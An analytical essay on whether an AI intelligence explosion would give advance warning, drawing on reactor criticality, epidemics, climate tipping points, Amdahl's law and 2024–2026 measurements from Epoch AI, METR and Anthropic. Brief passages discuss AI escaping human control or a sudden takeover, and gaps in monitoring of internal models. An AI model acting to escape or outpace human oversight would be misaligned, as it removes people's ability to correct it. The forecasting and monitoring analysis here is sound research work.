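Nuclear engineers face a similar threshold when they start a reactor. A source supplies neutrons, and each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. Below k = 1, the neutron count settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). Operators withdraw the control rods in steps, wait for the count to settle and plot its inverse. Suppose that equal steps give 100, 125, 167 and 250 counts per second. The inverse falls by about 0.002 per step, from 0.010 to 0.004, so it should reach zero after two more steps, when the reaction becomes self-sustaining.

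This is the same extrapolation as in the failure forecast method for volcanoes, but the conditions are far better because the operators control k, they can stop between steps, and the source barely changes in the meantime. The count also takes longer to settle as k approaches 1, which is critical slowing down. AI companies have no comparable control over k. They may raise it by releasing a better coding model to their own researchers, without knowing by how much.

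In an epidemic, the corresponding number is the reproduction number, which is how many people each case infects on average. If it is 0.6, 100 imported cases lead to about 250 cases in total, so 40% of all cases are imported. If it is 0.9, only 10% are imported. Health officials can therefore estimate the reproduction number by tracing where cases came from, without measuring how slowly outbreaks fade.

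Tracing the origin of AI improvements could work in the same way, since a share k of progress comes from earlier progress and 1 − k from outside. But k is different from the share of research that AI carries out. An AI model might write 80% of a company's code while k remained low, if a better model would speed up the research only a little. Anyone doing the tracing would have to identify which advances happened because the latest model was better than the one before it.

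### Average progress would show the change first

Reactor operators rely mainly on the average count rather than its fluctuations. The same approach would work better for AI in the simple model above. If the outside contribution b stays the same, raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the steady improvement per generation from 2b to 5b. If random pushes typically equal 30% of b, comparing averages would detect the change after about four generations at each gain, with both error rates at 5%. The autocorrelation test would need 134. Even if the random pushes were typically as large as b, comparing averages would need only about 35.

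Critical slowing down would add useful information only if the outside contribution fell while the gain rose. In this example, average progress would stay the same if the outside contribution fell by 60%. That could happen if a company moved its researchers to other work as AI took over, or if their ideas became much harder to find. I. J. Good's machine is the extreme case, with no outside contribution. In the 60% case, the trend would look reassuring, but the next burst would have two and a half times the total effect of an equal burst before the change.

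The research equation from economics gives an even less favourable result for critical slowing down. Suppose that outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, grow at a steady rate n, and that effective research labour is those inputs multiplied by A^η. The exponent η describes how strongly better AI increases that labour. The gain is then k = λη/β. With AI doing all the research, η is 1 and k equals the returns ratio r, so the threshold is the one used earlier. The growth rate of A follows

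dg/dt = g × [λn − β(1 − k)g]

and settles at λn/(β(1 − k)). Small disturbances around this steady rate fade at the rate λn, which doesn't depend on k. If λ is 1 and outside inputs triple every year, a disturbance halves in 7.6 months, whether the gain is 0.5 or 0.9.

This is because a higher gain makes each unit of progress remove less of the disturbance but makes progress proportionally faster, and the two effects cancel. Steady growth is five times as fast at a gain of 0.9 as at 0.5. As the gain k approaches 1, the steady growth rate rises towards infinity but doesn't lose its stability as the ball in the flattening bowl does. The warning would therefore be in the growth rate itself rather than in how it recovers.

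However, recovery would slow if outside inputs grew more slowly. Suppose companies bought fewer chips and hired fewer researchers, so that n halved. Disturbances would take twice as long to fade, even though k hadn't changed and steady growth had halved. A monitor relying on critical slowing down would raise the alarm during a slowdown in AI progress.

These results come from solving simplified equations, not from AI data, and a real loop will behave less neatly. Recovery slows in calendar time in only one of the two equations, but in both, average growth rises as the gain approaches 1, unless something offsets it.

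### Measuring the gain directly

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback loop from its parts, which doesn't require observing a recovery from disturbances. They multiply three responses: how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort, research effort to AI capability, and capability to better algorithms. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power.

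They take the first response to be 1 and the third to be about 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a one-point rise in the index increases research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they see signs that it is growing.

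Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.6. This is a reasonable rough estimate of k, though it describes long-run responses rather than what happened between one model and the next. If k were 0.6, the loop would multiply the effect of an outside improvement by 2.5 but could not run away.

The estimate is too uncertain to be reassuring. The value of 1 for the first response assumes algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year at the largest training scale to tenfold. With everything else unchanged, 2.5-fold growth lowers the gain to about 0.5, while tenfold growth raises it to about 1.2, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining.

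Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster as a result, the same algorithmic progress implies weaker returns to research and a lower gain. Cunningham and colleagues don't know what share of research spending goes to internal coding, so they can't say how large the correction should be.

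Errors in estimating the gain matter more as the gain rises. If the estimate is 0.6 and is off by up to 0.1, a burst's total effect is between 2 and 3.3 times its original size. If the estimate is 0.9 with the same margin of error, the total effect is at least five times the original size and could be unlimited.

A gain above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. After that, progress depends on parts that AI may not be able to speed up. An observer who correctly measures a gain above 1 could therefore still be wrong to predict a prolonged explosion.

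Companies could reduce the uncertainty by deliberately disturbing the system. Dakos says small experimental disturbances are the most direct way to measure recovery in an ecosystem, since the experimenter knows when each one began and how large it was. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. They also want randomised trials of how much research productivity rises with extra capability.

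One such trial could give half the teams a newer model and the other half one that is five index points weaker. The newer model should raise productivity by about 57% at 9% per point, or by about 112% at the 15% per point needed for a self-sustaining loop. If teams' output typically varies by a factor of about 1.6, a trial with 60 teams in each group could distinguish these two effects with a 5% risk of error either way. The trial would have to run long enough to measure research results, not just lines of code. The other two responses would also remain uncertain, so even a precise result could not settle whether the gain is above 1.

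## When would a jump come with no precursor?

Estimating the feedback gain gives warning only if the gain changes slowly enough for someone to measure it again in time. If one new model raised the gain from 0.6 to 1.5, the latest estimate would have looked safe until the day researchers started using that model.

Whether a jump has a precursor depends on its cause. A system can be pushed out of a stable state by a random shock or by conditions that change faster than it can follow. AI research could also jump because of one huge improvement, because people stop holding it back, or because a new method makes growth respond more strongly to capability.

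### Random shocks

Critical slowing down occurs only when a stable state is weakening, but a large enough disturbance can push a system out of a stable state that hasn't weakened. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this noise-induced tipping and describes it as intrinsically unpredictable.

In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) simulated a system with two stable states. In one run, they gradually weakened the state the system was in, so that it would disappear after 900 time units. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the system jumped. In another run, they kept conditions constant, made the random pushes two and a half times as strong, and waited for a chance jump. Neither measure rose in the 900 time units before that jump.

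Ditlevsen and Johnsen then looked for the same rise in variance and autocorrelation before Dansgaard-Oeschger events, the abrupt warmings of the last ice age recorded in Greenland ice cores. Neither rose significantly before any of the events, so they concluded that chance had caused the jumps. The times between events are also random in the same way as the times between ideas in the model by Li and colleagues.

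Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured recovery more directly. Large volcanic eruptions briefly cool the climate, so he used hundreds of them as natural disturbances and tracked the response in eight kinds of ice-core record. The response stayed the same as the abrupt warmings approached, which supports Ditlevsen and Johnsen. But some key records showed larger responses and slower recovery before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods. Lohmann could detect this only by averaging over 22 climate cycles. A single cycle had only about 35 large eruptions in some 2,200 years, too few for the method to have given a warning at the time.

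Ditlevsen and Johnsen also dispute the earlier finding that autocorrelation rose before eight out of eight ancient climate shifts. If the random pushes keep the same strength, variance rises along with autocorrelation as a state becomes less stable, so they don't accept a rise in autocorrelation alone as a warning. Variance can rise alone if the pushes get stronger while the state's stability stays the same. The market crashes described earlier showed that pattern.

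Some systems give no warning of a jump even when a gradual change in conditions causes it. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model by Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham of a three-species food chain spread across six patches of habitat. A small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, yet the variance of the three populations doesn't change as the extinction approaches. UC Davis' *Climate 'Tipping Points' May Arrive Without Warning, Says Top Forecaster* quotes Hastings as saying that people may see some effects of climate change on ecosystems only once those effects are dramatic.

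If bursts of progress faded while AI was below some level of capability but fed on themselves above it, a shock such as a lucky discovery or a surge of investment could push AI past that level and start a runaway. An observer would see ordinary progress and then a burst that didn't fade. Even with perfect monitoring, the observer could learn only how often such shocks happen on average. If they came once a decade on average, the chance of one in the next year would be about 10%, however calm the previous year had been.

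### Change that is too fast

A system can also fail because its stable state moves. The system follows with a lag, and if the lag gets too large, it can no longer follow the state at all. This failure is called rate-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate it in a simple model of the Earth's temperature, moving conditions smoothly between the same start and end points at different speeds. At a speed of 0.18 per year, the temperature falls behind and then catches up, but at 0.19 it never catches up.

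In the simplest version, the lag is the speed of the change multiplied by the time the system needs to recover. This probably applies better to the safeguards around AI than to AI progress itself. Suppose safety testing trails the newest models by three months, and the gap becomes dangerous when it exceeds one doubling of capability. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the gap is two thirds of a doubling. If the doubling time falls below three months, the gap becomes dangerous even though the testing has not gotten worse.

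The usual warning signs may be missing because the stable state doesn't have to weaken. But Ashwin and colleagues expect that some cases could still be predictable. One of their examples is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where λ rises at a constant speed v. The system follows its moving target as long as v is less than μ, and recovers from small disturbances at the rate 2√(μ − v). If the speed crept up over time, recovery would slow and reach zero at the critical speed. If the speed went from safe to unsafe in one step, there would be no slowing to observe. An observer who knew the critical speed could simply watch the speed.

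### One very large improvement

In the random-arrival model, a single idea can raise capability by as much as tenfold. Li and colleagues calculate that, at the usual starting pace, the first such idea arrives after 14.95 months on average. Until it arrives, nothing changes, and the chance that it will arrive in the next month stays at about 6.5%.

When the first idea arrives, capability jumps tenfold, and with ε at 0.39 the next idea comes about two and a half times as fast on average. Around ten months then remain until the blow-up, which would be useful if the observer knew growth was accelerating. But the first idea's arrival is no evidence of acceleration, because the wait for it follows the same distribution under steady growth. The ideal observer therefore needed five such ideas, and by then had only about a week left.

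Other technologies have made huge jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nearly 40 historical trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. In 2020, it reported ten clear jumps of more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes, and the first nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

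These counts don't give the chance of a jump in AI. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because people had suggested them as likely examples of sudden progress, so jumps are probably overrepresented. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. For example, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived.

People who expect gradual progress in AI can point out that several of the jumps were in measures that few people were competing to improve, such as the size of the largest ship. When many companies compete on the same measure, someone usually sells a slightly worse version first. But one jump in a measure that matters could be enough, and the record shows that such jumps are possible. AI Impacts also noticed that sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps, though it hadn't checked this carefully. If that holds for AI,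 a sudden jump should make observers take more seriously the possibility that the growth rate has changed.

### Removing the last human bottleneck

Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks 100 times faster than people, who still do the rest at the old speed. The overall speed of research is then

speed = 1/((1 − f) + f/100)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. The table applies it to AI that is 100 or 1,000 times faster than people. These figures, like the others in this subsection, are calculated, not measured.

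| Share of tasks that AI does | Overall speed, AI 100 times faster | Overall speed, AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

While people do half the work, even extremely fast AI can only double the pace. Most of the gain comes when the last of the work is automated, and that final step gets larger as AI gets faster. Going from 99% to 100% automation doubles the pace in the middle column but multiplies it by eleven in the last one.

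Gradual automation would still give plenty of warning. If f, the share of the work done by AI, rose from zero by two percentage points a month, AI would be doing all the work after 50 months. If AI worked 100 times faster than people, the overall pace would double by month 25 and reach ten times its original level in month 45. An observer who noticed the doubling would have about 20 months to react before the pace reached that level.

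An observer could also mistake steady automation for a feedback loop heading towards a blow-up. The inverse of the speed is 1 − 0.99f, so if f rises steadily, the doubling time falls in a straight line almost to zero, just as it does under the growth law for self-improvement. The observer could tell them apart only at the end, when automation is complete and the pace levels off at 100 times the original.

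The share f is a share of research time, which can differ greatly from a share of output. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI writes 80% of the code, f is only 24%, and research would be about 1.3 times as fast.

A jump in f would come with little or no warning. If one new model took f from 50% to 100%, the pace would rise fiftyfold. A jump from 90% to 100% would still raise it elevenfold.

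The pace could also stay flat while f rose. Suppose a person has to check everything AI does, and checking takes as long as doing the work. Automation then doesn't raise the pace until the checking stops. If checking takes half as long, full automation only doubles the pace. When the company drops the checks, the pace rises another fiftyfold, perhaps on the same day. A management decision would cause that jump, after AI's abilities had been visibly improving for years.

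If the pace of improvement jumps m-fold at full automation, the time to blow-up falls from 16.65 months to 16.65/m months, as in the earlier fourfold example. The next table gives this time and a rough estimate of how soon a test would detect the jump. The estimate assumes an observer who sees every 1% improvement, knows the old pace and the size of the jump, and accepts one false alarm every ten years.

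| Jump in pace | Time from jump to blow-up | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.3 months | About a month |
| 4 times | 4.2 months | About six days |
| 10 times | 51 days | About a day |
| 100 times | 5 days | About an hour |

A large jump is easy to detect once it has happened, so better statistics would hardly help. The observer has little warning time left because the jump used up most of it.

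The last two rows can't be taken literally, since training runs take months. Computing power could also limit the jump. If 5% of research time were spent waiting for experiments that AI couldn't speed up, automating everything else would make research 17 times as fast, not 100. Forethought still expects a large increase once AI can do all the research, because soon afterwards companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

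### The dispute over warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could escape human control, is the best-known sceptic about advance warning. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is mainly about how people react to evidence. A fire alarm reveals a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected no comparable event for AI, so he thought experts would keep disagreeing until it was too late.

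Yudkowsky pointed out that even inventors can miss what is coming. Two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. Three years before he ran the first chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi thought one was very unlikely. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not that the evidence was missing. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply if every chart showed AI progress accelerating and nobody felt able to act on it.

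Yudkowsky compares the jump to a nuclear reactor starting up. In 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite. Each layer was much like the last, but eventually the gain passed 1. It reached about 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that ordinary, incremental progress can suddenly produce a completely different kind of behaviour.

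The reactor did have a precursor, but someone who only counted bricks would have missed it. Fermi's team used the rising neutron count to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical, much as reactor operators predict criticality when they withdraw control rods.

The runaway was also fast because neutron generations are short. At a gain of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which would be almost 290 years if each AI generation took three months. With the same three-month generations, improvements would double every 22 months at a gain of 1.1 and every five months at 1.5. Crossing the threshold alone would therefore not cause a sudden runaway in AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that the amplification becomes more apparent as development cycles get shorter. It adds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that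 the loop sustains itself, because more people or computing power can also produce it.

The analogy works better if the gain can rise in large steps. Yudkowsky cites human evolution, in which brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's led to entirely new abilities, such as space travel. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. AI companies do look for useful abilities, so he expects them to find and sell weaker versions first. Before any system can do all AI research, a slightly worse one should already be speeding it up.

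A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, also rejects the idea that people will do all the research until a superintelligence suddenly takes over. Researchers were already delegating small tasks to AI, and each generation of models could take on more of the work. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher put off coding until it came back. Measuring the drop in research output during such outages could show roughly how much AI was contributing.

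Christiano's test for gradual change is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and he expects that it will. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than 23 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be obvious.

If world output followed the growth law, it would pass this test for any ε up to 2. With ε at 0.39, the four-year doubling would end almost nine years before the one-year doubling began. But the economy could fail the test even if AI progress accelerated smoothly. The central path from full automation to blow-up takes 16.65 months, and factories and power plants might barely have changed by then. A failed test would mean the economy had no long warning, but AI researchers might still have seen the acceleration.

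The dispute has had one small test. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level results in July 2025. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had given the outcome about twice the probability Christiano had. The result also had a precursor, as a Google DeepMind system had come within a point of gold a year earlier.

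The rising share of research that companies attribute to AI suggests that Christiano was right that weaker systems would help first, but a jump could still come at the end. In the bottleneck calculation, automating 90% of research makes it nine times as fast, and automating the last 10% multiplies that speed by eleven.

### A new method that changes the growth law

A new training method could change ε, which measures how strongly growth responds to capability, without changing the current growth rate, so no measurement of that rate could reveal the change in advance. Suppose ε is 0.1 and capability doubles in 4.5 months at the current growth rate, so the blow-up is 64.9 months away. If a new method then raises ε to 1.1, the growth rate that day stays the same, but the blow-up is only 5.9 months away.

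The earlier calculation for an unknown starting date, with 1% ideas and one false alarm every ten years, puts detection about 3.4 months after the change, which leaves two and a half months. This assumes the observer is testing for an explosion of this strength against a steady trend. An observer who had got used to a slow acceleration might take longer.

The comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* contain a stronger version of this worry. The post lists evidence that software alone could drive an explosion, such as progress that keeps accelerating after growth in the chip supply slows. Its author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

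One commenter objects that an explosion may depend on an ability that AI can scale up but people barely can, such as learning from very few experiments. People might not recognise this limit as a bottleneck, because it has always been there. We could then learn nothing from trends in human research about what happens once AI removes the bottleneck, just as we could learn nothing from the years before COVID-19 about how fast the virus would spread.

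The author replies that early automated researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. If returns to that kind of research turned out to be too low for an explosion, that would be evidence against one. The commenter answers that low returns from one model could show only that its own abilities weren't enough, and that the next model might still be different.

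Both can be right. If there are ten equally likely levels of ability at which an explosion could start, and the first four have passed without one, the chance that one starts at the next level rises from one in ten to one in six. If there was also an even chance at the start that no level would trigger an explosion, the overall chance of an explosion falls from 50% to 37.5%. The safe record makes an explosion less likely overall, but gives no reason to think the next model is safer than the last.

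A change in the growth law might still have a precursor outside the growth data. Researchers normally try a new method on small models before using it on large ones. Those trials could show that it improves faster with scale or needs far fewer experiments. They would give warning only if small trials predict what happens in large systems, which is uncertain, and if researchers run enough of them before the company adopts the method.

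### Missing precursors and unmeasured ones

Boettiger and colleagues distinguish systems that produce no warning signal from systems whose signal is too weak to detect in the available data. More data could help detect a weak signal, but only advance preparation can help when there is no signal.

It is often hard to know which case applies. Lohmann reviews earlier studies of the Greenland warmings, which disagreed even though they mostly used the same kind of temperature record. One found no warning signals, another found some when it averaged over all the events, and others found significant signals before many events when they looked only at certain frequencies. A more recent ice core showed variability falling instead of rising. "No precursor" may therefore mean just that nobody has found one in the measures they have tried.

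Nuclear weapons had precursors that few people could see. The public record of explosives showed no sign of a jump until August 1945, but physicists had published the discovery of fission in 1939, and Fermi's reactor had run two and a half years before the first bomb test. People on the bomb project had years of warning that the public didn't have. AI companies could create a similar gap by using their best models internally before releasing them.

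Regulators could also miss a jump if they track only computer hardware. Forethought notes that most proposals for governing AI rely on such tracking, but a software explosion could happen on chips that a company already owns. Forethought therefore wants monitoring to cover research progress and the most powerful systems that companies use internally.

A useful measure of the human bottleneck would be the share of a project's total time spent on human work or waiting for human decisions. In the calculation with AI 100 times faster, that share is 92% when AI does 90% of the tasks, and removing that time entirely would make research about twelve times as fast. When AI does 99% of the tasks, the share is half, and removing it would only double the pace. A company that tracked this share would know roughly how large a jump was still possible, even if it couldn't predict when a new model or a management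 decision would cause it.

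## What do current measurements of AI progress show, and how late did they show it?

AI progress sped up in 2024, and at Anthropic it probably sped up again in late 2025. These changes give some idea of how long observers take to notice faster progress, though neither was an intelligence explosion. Analysts using public data took up to 20 months to report the 2024 change. No one at Anthropic published a figure for about a year, even though the company had all the internal data.

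### The 2024 break in the Epoch index

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that the research organisation Epoch AI originally built from nearly 40 benchmarks, and mentions revealing changes in the pace of progress as one possible use. The index is logarithmic, like the Elo scale in chess, so a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in a model's odds of solving a given question.

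Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In a summary of the analysis, Epoch AI says the score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

To find a break like this, analysts try many possible dates. For each one, they fit a straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, and they keep the date that gives the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so analysts accept the break only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters. They have to wait until there are enough scores after the change to estimate the new slope.

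The newest model in Epoch AI's data came out on 17 December 2025, and Aigazine was reporting the finding by 25 December, about 20 months after the break. For comparison, Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation.

The scores suggest that someone with the index could have noticed the change much sooner, although nobody could have run this test in 2024 because Epoch developed the method behind the index only in 2025. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. At the old trend of 8 points a year, the best score would have reached about 132.8 by 17 December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 came out. o1 scored 142.3, with an uncertainty range of 139.9 to 143.8. Even if GPT-4 Turbo's true score was at the top of its range, the old trend would have reached only about 135.

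This suggests that an alarm was possible after eight months, although it would have relied heavily on one model. The eight-month estimate also uses scores that Epoch calculated later, with more benchmarks and more models. An observer in 2024 would have had noisier scores and might reasonably have waited for another release.

The old trend is uncertain too. In Epoch's table, no model beat the original GPT-4 of March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus came out at the end of February 2024, so the 2024 acceleration followed almost a year in which the best score hardly moved. Some of the rapid growth afterwards may have come from other companies catching up with GPT-4 and then overtaking it, rather than from a lasting change in how fast the field could improve.

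Finding a break also doesn't prove that the change was sudden. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single break it tests for. If the rate had risen by the same amount every year, the best-fitting break in an evenly spaced record would fall exactly in the middle. Epoch's record runs from December 2021 to December 2025, so its midpoint is December 2023, only four months before the reported break.

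### One step or a rising rate

A single move to a faster exponential would shorten doubling times once, whereas a runaway would keep shortening them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one break and a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve just because it fits past data.

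Three of four measures had accelerated: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained below) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

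The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, had not accelerated. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under these limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

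The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress on research judgement, which is harder to check, might not have sped up as much.

Through September 2026, the public record looked like a single step followed by steady growth, though it doesn't rule out a runaway. Straight lines predicted well, but so did several curves with a rising rate, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. A later analysis by Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Scores rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167 in September 2026).

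The newest score makes this less clear. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, puts the best score in November 2026 at 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have given about 168. This one release raises the average rate since GPT-5 from 16 points a year to 19.

A single jump of this size doesn't establish a new trend. The best score also rose by six points between September and December 2024, when o1 came out, and growth over the following two years stayed close to linear. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, so a difference of a few points between two versions of the index may not be real.

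### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that it has timed skilled people doing. It then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

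In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, since they all end at the same point, so the three estimates are not successive measurements of a shrinking doubling time.

At 89 days per doubling, the two years from the start of 2024 contain about 8.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the three years from the start of 2023 contain about 8.4. This rough calculation leaves almost no growth for 2023, when nobody beat GPT-4. The figures fit a pause followed by fast growth at least as well as they fit a smoothly rising rate.

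Analysts disagree about when the faster trend began. Epoch AI reports a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start around February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration, and the detection lag is seven or eight months longer than the October date implies.

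METR's own correction matters less. In March 2026 it revised its modelling assumptions, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about four weeks of progress.

The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes. The upper limit was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. By April 2026, the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

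Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer include the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The estimate of that length, the model's horizon, then depends on extrapolating beyond the longest tasks, and a few successes or failures can change it greatly. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours could be hard to distinguish from one with a horizon of 100 hours.

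Faster progress makes this happen sooner. Suppose METR added tasks ten times as long, up to 160 hours. The longest would take a person four working weeks. At 89 days per doubling, models would reach the new limit in about ten months. If the doubling time had halved, they would reach it in five. METR would have to create and time long tasks faster just when acceleration made the results most important.

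Requiring a higher success rate keeps the measured horizon within the range of the tasks for longer. Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, which at the same growth rate would add about ten months compared with the 50% horizon. But older models had about the same 80% horizon, even though Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had set a record. An observer could have concluded that progress was fast or that it had stalled, depending on which success rate they chose.

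Ord makes a more basic objection by comparing the time horizon to mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it fails. An agent with a 1% chance of failing in each hour of work has a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the horizon to about 693 hours, but raises success on one-hour tasks only from 99% to 99.9%. An agent that never failed would have an infinite horizon.

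An infinite time horizon would mean that the agent was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and Ord doubts that a longer horizon would by itself make generation times fall quickly. A time horizon heading for infinity is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, even if METR had an unlimited supply of longer tasks.

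### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it interview staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

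Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Globaia reports that scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This would have been hard to see from released models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make a faster rate much more plausible. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

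The estimates rose as more scores became available. In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7. METR published its estimate of 1.9 on 5 November, which Infobae says was higher because METR included newer models. Counting from October 2025, the lag was about 11 months for the 1.5 figure and 13 months for METR's.

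An insider could in principle have detected the change sooner. The old and new trends diverge by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. Epoch's 90% range for a recent model typically extends about three points either way. If the old trend were known exactly, a single model on the new trend would have an even chance of standing out from the old one after two and a half months and a 95% chance after five. These are best-case figures, because new models arrive irregularly and some are better than the trend for reasons that don't last.

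People also had to be willing to believe the signal. In May 2026, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic's February risk report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached its threshold for a dramatic acceleration, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July already had. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing on 2 November that the threshold might be near, and on 10 November that readers should treat it as reached.

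Many forecasters had expected less acceleration. thezvi says METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Globaia, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in August put the chance of a pace as fast as METR found at less than 4%.

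### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it considers this number very uncertain. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

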